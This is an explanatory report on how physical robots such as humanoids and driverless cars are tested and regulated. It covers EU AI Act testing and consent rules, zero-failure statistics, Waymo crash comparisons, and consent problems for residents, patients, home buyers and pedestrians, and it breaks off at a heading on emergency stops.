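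The second route, Article 60, is for tests outside a sandbox. The provider, the company that develops the system, writes a testing plan and sends it to the national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale. The definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a* require the plan to cover the test's objectives and methods, where and how long it will run, which people it will involve, and how the company will monitor it. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider can treat the test as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.

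The provider must also register most tests in an EU database. A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and its subjects must give informed consent, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* sets out. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

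The authority can inspect the test without warning. After a serious incident, the provider must reduce the danger at once or suspend the test until it has done so. If it does neither, it must end the test. The authority can also suspend or end the test itself, or order changes to it. These supervisory powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 76*.

#### Does Article 60 apply to robots?

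As first enacted, Article 60 applied to few robots. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) noted that it covered only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment. A robot used for one of those purposes could qualify, but most high-risk robots count as high-risk because they are covered by EU product laws, which are listed in Annex I.

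The condition about reversal also suggests that legislators were thinking of software. A manager can ignore a program's bad ranking of job applicants, but nobody can reverse a humanoid's fall onto a resident.

The 2026 amendment extended Article 60 to products in Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices and toys. But it also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, which already included cars and drones. Article 60 therefore now applies to a surgical robot, but still not to a factory arm or, most likely, to the care-home humanoid.

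For Section B products, legislators added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests. A state that does so must adopt a framework and notify the European Commission before using it. The company and the national authority must then agree on a testing plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. The framework must include most of the conditions in Article 60, including the time limit, informed consent and qualified oversight, but it can omit registration and the ability to reverse the system's decisions.

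Suppose the humanoid counts as a high-risk AI system because it relies on AI for balance and because machinery law requires an outside body to assess it. EU machinery law exempts research machines built for temporary use in laboratories, but this exemption would not cover a trial in a care home. Without a national framework, the manufacturer might therefore have to show that the humanoid meets the full requirements before running the trial meant to test whether it does. Article 60a can resolve this by setting aside the product law's requirements "to the extent necessary" to enable the test.

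Under the Act's definition, a real-world test does not count as putting a system on the market if it meets the conditions of Article 57, on sandboxes, or Article 60. Legislators did not add Article 60a to that definition. The omission is probably an oversight, but a cautious manufacturer may want its lawyers to look at it. The amendment came into force only on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, so national frameworks have had little time to develop.

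### Humanoids at work and at home

Most humanoid trials take place on private property, where none of the road schemes apply. Figure, an American robot maker, reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. That month Agility Robotics, also American, reported that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. Both figures come from the makers and measure output, not safety. People also stayed out of Digit's work area while it was running, so the trial provided little evidence of how it would behave in a crowd.

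Homes are a more demanding test. In October 2025 the robot maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for household chores, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. If NEO cannot do a chore by itself, then with the owner's permission a 1X employee can look through its cameras and operate it remotely. The company can use what it learns to improve the robot. The customer is therefore helping to test NEO, but the arrangement is legally a sale, so the rules for trials do not apply.

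### The charter's two conditions

The European Parliament's 2017 charter would have been stricter with these companies. It requires an ethics committee's approval before a real-world trial and makes no exception for private property, so Figure, Agility and 1X would each have needed that approval.

None of the permit schemes in Japan, California or Britain requires an ethics committee's approval. Article 60 leaves in place any ethics review that other laws require but does not add one. Medical robots are the main exception, because under EU medical device law a company cannot start a clinical investigation if an ethics committee has given a negative opinion. In the United States, federal rules on ethics review mostly cover research that the government funds or that supports an application to the Food and Drug Administration, so a company testing a household robot with its own money usually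 falls outside them.

An ethics committee would judge whether the car is safe enough to test, as the DMV does, but also whether the test has scientific merit, and therefore whether the knowledge is worth exposing people to the risk. The European Parliament wanted a mixture of lawyers, philosophers, robotics experts and lay people to make this judgement. The research organisation would monitor an approved trial until it ended. If the committee concluded that researchers were conducting the trial unethically, it should consider withdrawing its approval, and the research should stop.

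Committee review would work better in a university than in a company. A committee normally reviews research by its own institution's employees, and a robotics start-up may have no committee. If it sets one up, the members will know that a refusal could delay the product that everyone's salaries depend on. The Parliament required the review to be independent of the research, but did not explain how a small company could arrange this.

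The charter's second condition is that the risk should normally be no greater than in ordinary life. The full wording is very strict, because it also rules out risks "additional to" those that people normally face. Suppose a company adds 10 test cars, each as dangerous as an ordinary car, to a town with 10,000 ordinary cars. A pedestrian who meets a test car is in no more danger than usual, but the total danger from cars has risen by 0.1 per cent. The trial would pass if the committee compared individual cars, but fail if it counted additional risk. If the test cars replaced 10 ordinary ones, the trial would pass by either measure.

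Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets a clearer standard, requiring the cars it will eventually authorise to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Most robots have no such comparison. The humanoid's trial would fail the charter's test on almost any reading, because a 60-kilogram machine falling on them at night is not a risk that care-home residents face in ordinary life. The word "normally" leaves the committee some discretion. The committee might reason that residents already risk lying on the floor until breakfast, and that a robot patrolling the corridor would make this less likely, but the charter does not specify whether a committee may offset one risk against another.

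## How much testing shows that a robot is safe?

Serious accidents are so rare that even a dangerous car usually completes the 50,000 miles of each Californian test stage without one. The amount of testing needed depends mainly on how rare an accident people want to rule out, and a short calculation gives the minimum.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a robot has the same small chance, *p*, of seriously injuring somebody in every hour of operation, and that one hour has no influence on the next. The chance of getting through one hour safely is 1 − *p*, so the chance of getting through *n* hours safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The more dangerous the robot, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would give a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value they cannot reject is the solution of

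(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a robot runs for 1,000 hours without injuring anybody, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 hours. This figure is the 95 per cent upper bound. A robot with a higher failure rate would injure somebody in at least 95 of 100 such tests. This doesn't mean that the tested robot has a 95 per cent chance of being safer than the bound.

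The same formula works for miles. If a car completes California's 50,000 miles without a crash, the test shows only that it crashes less often than about once every 17,000 miles. That upper limit is roughly 30 times the rate of reported crashes among American drivers.

### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, contains the best-known use of this calculation. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that they are no worse, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Reported injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the same calculation gives shorter distances, 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes.

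All of these figures are minimums, because they assume that nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that they cause 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, if they do. Over that distance, the self-driving cars would kill about 99 people, compared with about 124 for human drivers. By the same formula, the hypothetical region considering cars 10 per cent safer than its drivers would need about 51 billion miles of driving to show the difference.

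The human death rate used as a benchmark also changes. The American rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but has since stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot show, before release, that self-driving cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. But the required distance is much shorter if the cars are much safer, which later mattered for Waymo.

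### 300,000 hours with a humanoid

Suppose a regulator will allow the care-home humanoid into bedrooms if it causes fewer than one serious injury per 100,000 hours. The manufacturer then needs 300,000 injury-free hours, which 100 robots working eight hours a night would complete in a little over a year. A large company could afford this, but a start-up probably could not.

A robot that is safer than required can easily fail this test. If the humanoid is twice as safe as the regulator requires, it will cause 1.5 serious injuries on average in 300,000 hours, and has only a 22 per cent chance of causing none. Even a robot ten times as safe as required fails about one time in four. After one injury, the manufacturer needs about 474,000 hours of testing in total instead of 300,000.

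The regulator's standard isn't very strict either. At the permitted rate, 10,000 humanoids working eight hours every night would seriously injure about 290 people a year. A standard ten times stricter would require 3 million hours of testing without a serious injury.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the robot stays the same throughout the test, but manufacturers update its software, often to fix problems found during the test. Strictly, the count should restart after every update that could affect safety. Nobody would ever finish testing that way, so companies add up the miles from different versions. This is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the last. But an update that improves how the humanoid climbs stairs may make it worse at standing still while somebody leans on it, and the hours of testing before the update provide no evidence about that.

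The test conditions must also resemble the conditions of later use. A humanoid that spends seven hours a night in an empty corridor and one hour near residents accumulates 300,000 test hours quickly, but it is near someone it could fall on for only 37,500 of them. If the manufacturer then sells it to homes where residents need help all night, the danger per hour could be eight times higher than in the tests. Manufacturers are also likely to start their trials at easy sites.

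Finally, accidents can cluster, because robots with the same software share the same faults. Suppose that serious injuries come in batches of ten, each caused by a bad update to the whole fleet. After 300,000 hours without an injury, the manufacturer can claim fewer than one batch per 100,000 hours, which is up to ten injuries. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction zones, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. No Waymo had been in a construction-related freeway incident in Phoenix, so the crash record there would not have revealed the problem.

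### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo's driverless taxis have produced the largest body of evidence on how safe a robot is among the public. Most of the analysis comes from the company. In its peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues studied 56.7 million driverless miles. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. They built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same areas, and sorted crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

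To make the comparison with human drivers fair, the researchers concentrated on more serious crashes, because Waymo must report crashes that a human driver would never mention to the police. They also adjusted the human injury rate upward, because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

Waymo now publishes updated results on its website, using the same methods. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than the benchmark predicts, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the first figure would still be about 74 per cent. The second figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, a count of 3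 is compatible with a reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made a more independent comparison. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers read descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 64 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars, over about 50 million miles. They compared these with about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements of human drivers in the same cities, excluding freeways.

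| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a percentage of the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 32 | 25–40 |
| With non-fatal injury | 14 | 19 | 11–32 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 39 | 26–59 |
| Waymo hits a car from behind | 2 | 9 | 2–37 |
| Waymo is hit from behind | 13 | 60 | 35–103 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 24 | 3–169 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 119 | 38–369 |

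The overall reduction of 68 per cent is well established, because even the top of the interval is far below 100. The last three rows are inconclusive. With only three crashes involving cyclists, Waymo could be much safer for them than human drivers are, or several times more dangerous. Waymo's newer data give much better evidence about cyclists, with 9 cyclist injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 65.

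The overall figure also combines cities with different results. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, though this was based on very few miles. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not correct for this difference because they had no data on miles driven at each speed limit.

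About half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, which reduces injuries. Waymo replies that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated also fell by 82 per cent, and its airbags inflate even when the car is empty.

Even the IIHS study depends on Waymo for its mileage. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that people might have reported to the police, but Cruise did not publish comparable mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate its crash rate. They want the government to require every company to report its mileage. Their results apply only to Waymo, in the places where it was driving at the time. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president likewise says that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

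### What remains unproved about deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles nearly match Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove off. Waymo may not have been at fault, but these comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, for human drivers too. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

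The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This rate counts vehicles rather than deaths, so a fatal collision between two cars counts twice. At that rate, human-driven vehicles would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles the institute studied. Waymo's cars were involved in none, but cars as dangerous as human-driven ones would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same record.

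Over 271.3 million miles, one fatal crash would put the upper bound below this human rate and two would put it slightly above, so a single crash could change the conclusion. Waymo says it has not driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it does not publish a separate comparison for them. The large reduction in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but the data could still be missing a rare type of fatal accident.

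### Simulation, scenario tests and safety cases

Companies can't wait for 275 million miles of driving before releasing a car, so they also use evidence that accumulates faster, such as simulations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

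This is good evidence that the software does not repeat some fatal human mistakes. But the reconstructions include only crashes that human drivers had, and a robot may have accidents that no human driver would cause. The results also depend on the simulated road users reacting as real people would. Scenario tests on a closed track avoid some of the problems of simulation because the car and its brakes are real, but engineers still choose the scenarios.

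A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into one argument. Engineers start with a claim, such as "this humanoid will not seriously injure residents more than once per 100,000 hours", and divide it into smaller claims that they can test separately. Suppose the robot falls once per 1,000 hours, a resident is within reach 2 per cent of the time, and one in ten falls near a resident causes a serious injury. Multiplying these numbers gives 0.2 serious injuries per 100,000 hours, a fifth of the claimed limit. The engineers need only tens of thousands of hours of testing to measure how often the robot falls, and they can do much of that testing in a laboratory.

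But the multiplication assumes that falls are no more likely when a resident is nearby. If the robot falls mainly because residents grab its arm, someone is within reach at almost every fall. The rate is then about 10 serious injuries per 100,000 hours, or 50 times higher. A safety case makes this assumption explicit so a reviewer can challenge it, but only running the robot among real residents can show whether it is true.

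Good evidence from before a trial reduces how much the trial has to prove. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock ignored everything about a car except its mileage. He and his colleagues calculate how much safe driving adds to the confidence that people already had. Suppose a humanoid is either good, with one serious injury per million hours, or bad, with one per 50,000, and it works 100,000 hours without an injury. A regulator who began with a 10 per cent suspicion that it was bad should now put the chance below 2 per cent, while one who began at 50 per cent should still put it at 13 per cent. The regulator's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the company's earlier evidence and on whether anyone independent has checked it.

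### How little anyone knows about humanoids

There is far less public evidence for humanoids. Figure reported about 1,250 hours of operation from its trial at BMW. Even if nobody was hurt, the zero-failure bound is one serious injury per 420 hours. Agility's count of containers can't be used to calculate a bound because it doesn't include the hours worked. Home robots such as NEO are even harder to assess, because every home is different and only the manufacturer may know how long each robot has been running.

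Some reporting duties cover humanoids. In the US, employers must report work-related deaths to the workplace safety regulator within 8 hours, and amputations and hospital admissions within 24. Manufacturers of consumer products there must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. In the EU, manufacturers must report serious accidents that their consumer products cause. But these rules cover products or workplaces in general, and none requires manufacturers to publish how many hours their humanoids have operated. A regulator might learn that humanoids had injured three people in a year without knowing whether the robots had worked 10,000 hours or 10 million.

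Public databases have the same problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database by test mileage in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. But the incidents came from several jurisdictions and included near misses and software anomalies, so the figure cannot be compared with a human crash rate. Researchers have no figure for the total hours humanoid robots have operated, so they cannot calculate even a flawed rate for them.

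## Who has to consent to a robot, and can they?

The first care-home residents to live with a humanoid robot have to accept a risk of injury that even its manufacturer cannot quantify. They can still give informed consent if somebody tells them how uncertain the risk is, as people do when they join a trial of a new drug. But a resident with dementia may not understand the explanation, and a visitor who meets the robot in the corridor will probably never hear one.

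### What makes consent valid

The rules of consent, which come mainly from medicine and medical research, have five elements. Suppose a resident agrees to let the humanoid into her bedroom at night. She must be given the relevant information, including that the robot may fall on her. She must understand it, which her signature alone does not prove. Her agreement must be voluntary, so the home cannot threaten to move her to a worse room if she refuses. She must have capacity, the mental ability to make this particular decision. She must also be able to withdraw later without giving a reason.

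The European Parliament's charter defined autonomy as being able to make an informed, uncoerced decision about how to deal with a robot. Such a decision is hard to guarantee before every interaction, especially when a customer has no other way to get a service, which was the case that worried Riek and Howard.

Suppose a pharmacy replaces its counter staff with a robot, and the next pharmacy is an hour away. The robot can display a consent screen, and every customer who needs insulin will press "agree". This would satisfy the charter's wording but protect the pharmacy more than its customers. Keeping one person at the counter would give customers a real choice, because they could get insulin without using the robot. If the pharmacy will not do that, Riek and Howard's conclusion seems right, and the people who design and sell the robot have to make it safe enough for customers who cannot refuse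 it.

### Research participants

Volunteers in a laboratory come closest to giving valid consent. They usually choose to take part, a researcher explains the study, and they can leave. But some robot studies work only if the participants do not know everything about the study.

In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person controls the robot's movements and sometimes its speech, while participants may believe that it is acting by itself. The method lets researchers study how people would react to a robot that engineers cannot build yet. Riek and Howard report a concern that participants feel embarrassed when they learn of the deception, for example because they confided in the robot and a graduate student was operating it. They want researchers to use the method sparingly and to decide in advance what to tell participants and when, whether people can opt out, and what happens if the link between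 operator and robot fails.

A common compromise is to tell participants beforehand that the researchers are withholding some details, reveal afterwards that a person was operating the robot, and let participants withdraw their data. This is reasonable if the hidden fact would hardly have changed anyone's decision, but not in a study of a robot that helps people wash, because many people who would undress in front of a machine would not undress in front of a stranger watching through its cameras.

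Ethics committees may be poorly equipped to spot this difference. *A Framework for Ethical HRI Research* (2025), a textbook chapter on studies of human–robot interaction, argues that ethics review often comes from medical research and may be inadequate for robots. A committee used to drug trials will ask about physical injury but may not think to ask who is watching through the robot's cameras.

#### Article 61

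For companies that test high-risk AI systems in the EU, Article 61 of the AI Act contains the consent rules. The Act's preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 141*, lists consent among the guarantees that people need because of the possible consequences of testing. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must obtain consent before a person takes part, and must first explain:

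- the nature and objectives of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause
- the conditions of the test, including how long the person will take part
- the right to refuse, or to withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or suffering for it
- how to ask for the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions to be reversed or disregarded
- the test's EU-wide identification number and a contact for further information

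The provider must date and document the consent and give a copy to the person or their legal representative. A person who withdraws can also ask the provider to delete their personal data immediately and permanently, but withdrawal does not affect what the provider has already done. Law enforcement tests do not need consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the provider must delete their data afterwards.

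The list includes inconvenience but not risk, while a similar list in EU law on clinical trials includes both. The omission matters little for software that ranks job applicants, but a resident needs to know that a 60-kilogram machine could fall on her. The general duty to give "relevant" information probably covers this, but the rule would be clearer if it listed risk explicitly.

The humanoid's trial would probably come under Article 60a. According to Osborne Clarke's text, that article keeps the duty to obtain consent but not the duties on registration and reversal. Read literally, the consent rule would require the manufacturer to give residents an identification number that the test may not have, and to explain how to request a reversal that may be impossible. The drafters probably copied the consent rule without checking it against the duties they had left out.

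People may not understand even a complete explanation. Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues (2015) combined 103 studies of clinical trial participants. About three-quarters of the participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, but only a little over half could name at least one risk. Robots have one advantage over drugs, because a researcher can show people the machine, and even make it fall over, before they decide whether to consent.

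### Patients and people in care

Most surgical robots are remote-controlled. The surgeon sits at a console and moves the robot's arms, which hold the instruments inside the patient. The patient has to consent to the operation anyway, so the practical question is what the surgeon should tell them about the robot.

Whether the robot improves the result is relevant to a patient's consent, and a surgeon who calls it "more advanced" without mentioning trial results is advertising it. David Jayne and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 471 patients with rectal cancer to robotic or ordinary keyhole surgery. Surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8 per cent of the robotic operations and 12 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

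Patients may also need to know how often the surgeon has used the robot. In 2008 a surgeon in Washington State removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot. It was the surgeon's first such operation without an experienced colleague supervising. Taylor suffered serious complications and died four years later. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, had a duty to warn the hospital, as well as the surgeon, about the robot's dangers. Neither duty requires the company to warn the patient, who depends on what the surgeon chooses to pass on.

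American courts disagree about whether surgeons must reveal their inexperience. In 1996 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a jury to consider a brain surgeon's limited experience when deciding whether his patient had given informed consent. A year later, an appeals court in Washington State ruled that consent law did not require a surgeon to disclose his inexperience with a gallbladder operation. The US Food and Drug Administration has since advised patients to ask surgeons about their training, experience and results with robotic devices. This is good advice, but frightened patients may not think to ask, or may worry about offending the person about to operate, so it would be better if surgeons volunteered this information.

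#### Dementia and proxy consent

Dementia does not automatically remove a person's capacity to make decisions. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, people can make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate a choice. A resident who follows the explanation at teatime can therefore validly agree to a night visit from the humanoid. By two in the morning, she may have forgotten the conversation and find a strange machine beside her bed. Her valid consent would not stop her being frightened, so staff would have to ask again or introduce the robot each time.

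If a resident cannot decide whether to accept a robot, somebody else has to decide for them. Riek and Howard thought it reasonable to expect consent from nursing-home patients or their legal guardians. But relatives are only moderately good at predicting what a patient would choose. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies answered questions about hypothetical medical treatment. The proxies gave the patient's answer 68 per cent of the time. Most of the questions were about serious illness, so relatives may be better or worse at predicting whether a resident would mind a robot.

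A resident's own behaviour is important evidence of whether she objects to the robot. The Mental Capacity Act requires researchers studying people who lack capacity to consult someone who cares about the person, and generally to stop if the person appears to object. A resident who hits the humanoid or covers its cameras with a cardigan may be refusing it as clearly as she can. Staff who treat this only as a technical problem and call an engineer may be overriding a refusal.

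#### When the robot goes away

A right to withdraw protects people who want to get rid of a robot, but not people who suffer when they lose one they want to keep. Riek and Howard warned that people in therapy can form strong bonds with a robot, and that taking it away at the end of a project may undo the benefit or leave them worse off. They wanted researchers to weigh this harm in advance and plan for participants' needs afterwards. The European Parliament was also concerned about emotional attachment, particularly among children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

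Anyone who consents to a robot on behalf of a person with dementia should ask whether something simpler would do. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested Paro, a robotic baby seal, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Residents received the working robot, the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, or usual care. Paro improved mood and agitation compared with usual care, but its only advantage over the switched-off seal was that residents engaged with it more. A soft toy might therefore provide much of the comfort, and unlike a robot lent for a study, it would not have to be taken away when the study ends.

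Commercial robots can disappear too. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for young children, would probably stop working because it depended on the company's servers. Parents had to explain this to children who regarded Moxie as a friend. To weigh the risk that a child will lose a robot they are attached to, parents need to know before buying it whether it would keep working if its maker closed and how long the maker promises to support it.

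### Buyers, visitors and children

People who buy a household robot may not notice that the contract lets strangers see inside their home. For example, 1X's employees can remotely operate NEO, the company's $20,000 humanoid. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, the owner has to schedule each session and then approve the operator's access by voice or phone. Rings of light on the robot's ears change colour while the operator is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view and let owners mark rooms as off limits, but the operator could still see private items, such as letters, in the other rooms.

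These are good controls because the owner gives permission for each session rather than once for all of them. The documents from when sales opened are less impressive. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), pre-order customers confirmed that they had read and consented to the company's privacy policy. But 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated a day earlier, mainly covers the website, contact details and payments, and does not mention the robot's cameras or remote operators. It also states that the company does not knowingly collect personal information from children, which is plausible for a website but unlikely for a robot in a family home.

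Customers at that stage had only joined a waiting list, so this is less alarming than it sounds. The consent that matters comes when they buy, and 1X shows them the terms of sale then. They can cancel and recover their deposit until 14 days after the company invites them to order. Two weeks is enough time to read a contract, but most people probably won't. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 students to sign up for an invented social network whose terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. About 98 per cent missed the clause.

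Even a buyer who reads everything may have little room to refuse. The Jerusalem Post reported that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, conceded that remote operators would do most of the work at first, so an owner who never lets them in has an expensive robot with few skills. According to SMARTmania, owners can also forbid 1X to use their data to improve the robot. But Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that Børnich sees privacy as a sliding scale, with NEO working better the more data its owner gives up. This pressure doesn't make consent invalid, since nobody needs a humanoid to fold laundry, but it would be much closer to coercion for a disabled person who relied on the robot to get dressed.

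Consent to data collection also protects people less than they may expect. In 2020, test versions of the Roomba J7 robot vacuum photographed the homes of testers who had agreed to share data. SMARTmania recounts that contract workers in Venezuela labelling the images to train the software shared some of them in closed social media groups, including a picture of a woman on the toilet. The manufacturer and the labelling company called this a breach of contract.

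After NEO went on sale, TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot learning from data collected in their home (*Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*). Of the 870 people who answered, 47 per cent were unsure but still thought a housekeeping robot would be "awesome", 39 per cent called the idea awful and a total breach of privacy, and only 6 per cent were happy with the training. The respondents were self-selected from nearly half a million followers, so the percentages do not represent the public, but few accepted the arrangement without reservations even though they follow technology news.

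Visitors and children have not agreed to anything. A babysitter may not know that NEO has a remote operator, or what it means when its ears change colour. The charter's licence for users would forbid the owner to collect anyone's personal information without their explicit consent, so the owner would have to ask every visitor, including babysitters, plumbers and dinner guests. It would be simpler to schedule remote sessions only when no visitors are in the house, and to tell people who arrive unexpectedly that someone may be watching. Parents can consent for young children, but a teenager may reasonably object to an operator seeing his bedroom, and the robot's owner makes that decision in the app.

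### Workers and bystanders

A warehouse worker who has to share an aisle with a robot can in theory refuse by resigning. European data protection authorities therefore doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring by their employer, and the same doubt applies to physical risk. EU workplace law instead requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about the safety consequences of new technology, and forbids employers from punishing workers who leave their posts when facing serious and immediate danger. Consultation is weaker than consent because the employer can go ahead anyway, but it gives workers a chance to point out hazards, such as a robot's route crossing a path they use.

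Pedestrians do not even have an employer to complain to about a robot. Tesla tells riders in its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* that the car's external cameras record the road to help improve the service, and that the recordings are not linked to their Tesla account. The cameras may also record pedestrians, who are unlikely to read a notice for riders. Many pedestrians have no Tesla account, so the assurance about accounts is irrelevant to them.

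Critics argue that testing experimental cars on public roads is research on people without their consent. The company wants to learn how safe the car is, and pedestrians bear part of the risk while their movements provide part of the data. A university would need people's agreement before testing an experimental drug on them, and the critics think a car company should need it too.

The comparison with drug trials is imperfect, because a trial does something to a particular person, whereas a test car only passes people in the street, as thousands of other vehicles do. Learner drivers also put others at risk while they gain experience, and nobody asks pedestrians to consent to that. But a company can put the same faulty software in hundreds of cars, while a learner drives only one. The critics' case is therefore strongest where a test adds a new risk that nobody has measured, and weakest where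 there is good evidence that the car is no more dangerous than ordinary traffic.

Defenders of road testing reply that individual consent is impossible, since a single pedestrian could veto a trial for an entire city. They argue that democratic authorisation, public notice and limits on risk have to take its place. There is a precedent in medicine, where American rules allow some emergency research on unconscious patients without their consent if researchers first consult the community and publicise the study. But those patients must also have a life-threatening condition and a prospect of benefiting directly. A pedestrian gets no such benefit from being near a test car, although the city may eventually have safer roads.

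The three substitutes differ in how well they protect people. Authorisation can offer little protection. At the time of Uber's fatal crash in Arizona, the state allowed tests of self-driving cars under an order from its governor, without a permit scheme like California's. Governments also cannot assume that the public silently agrees. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 American adults in November 2021, 44 per cent thought widespread use of driverless cars would be bad for society, and 26 per cent thought it would be good. Most respondents had probably never seen a driverless taxi, so opinions may have changed since.

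Notice helps only people who can act on it. A sign on the test car gives a pedestrian perhaps two seconds to decide whether to cross in front of it, and it doesn't warn a blind pedestrian. Limits on how fast, where and in what weather the car can drive protect everybody, including people who never hear about the trial. This makes them more important than notice or authorisation, though only authorisation gives residents a say in whether the risk is worth taking.

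#### Refusal by traffic cone

In July 2023 San Francisco residents in an activist group called Safe Street Rebel found a way to refuse driverless cars. They placed traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars, which then stopped until somebody removed the cone. The group published videos of the method and encouraged others to copy it. It complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles and recorded people without their consent. Waymo called the protest vandalism.

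The activists were trying to influence the California Public Utilities Commission, which was about to vote on letting both companies charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. Residents spoke for hours at the hearing in August, but they had no power to veto the expansion, and the commission approved it by three votes to one.

The cones were a crude way to refuse consent. One protester could stop a car that other residents wanted to use, and a stationary car could block a bus. Nobody elected the activists, and their videos do not show how many people agreed with them. But the protest put pressure on the companies in a way that testimony at a hearing had not. A city that wants to avoid such protests could offer residents a better way to object, such as a local vote on where and when the cars may operate, or a complaints body with the power to suspend a trial on a particular street.

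## How does an emergency stop work on a robot?

An emergency stop is a standardised function that lets a person halt a machine's hazardous motion with a single action, usually pressing a red button on a yellow background. A machine's own safety sensors can also trigger a halt, called a protective stop, for example when somebody steps through a light beam. Factory robots have had emergency stop buttons for decades, but the cars in San Francisco had none that a passer-by could press, so the protesters used traffic cones.

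### From the button to standstill

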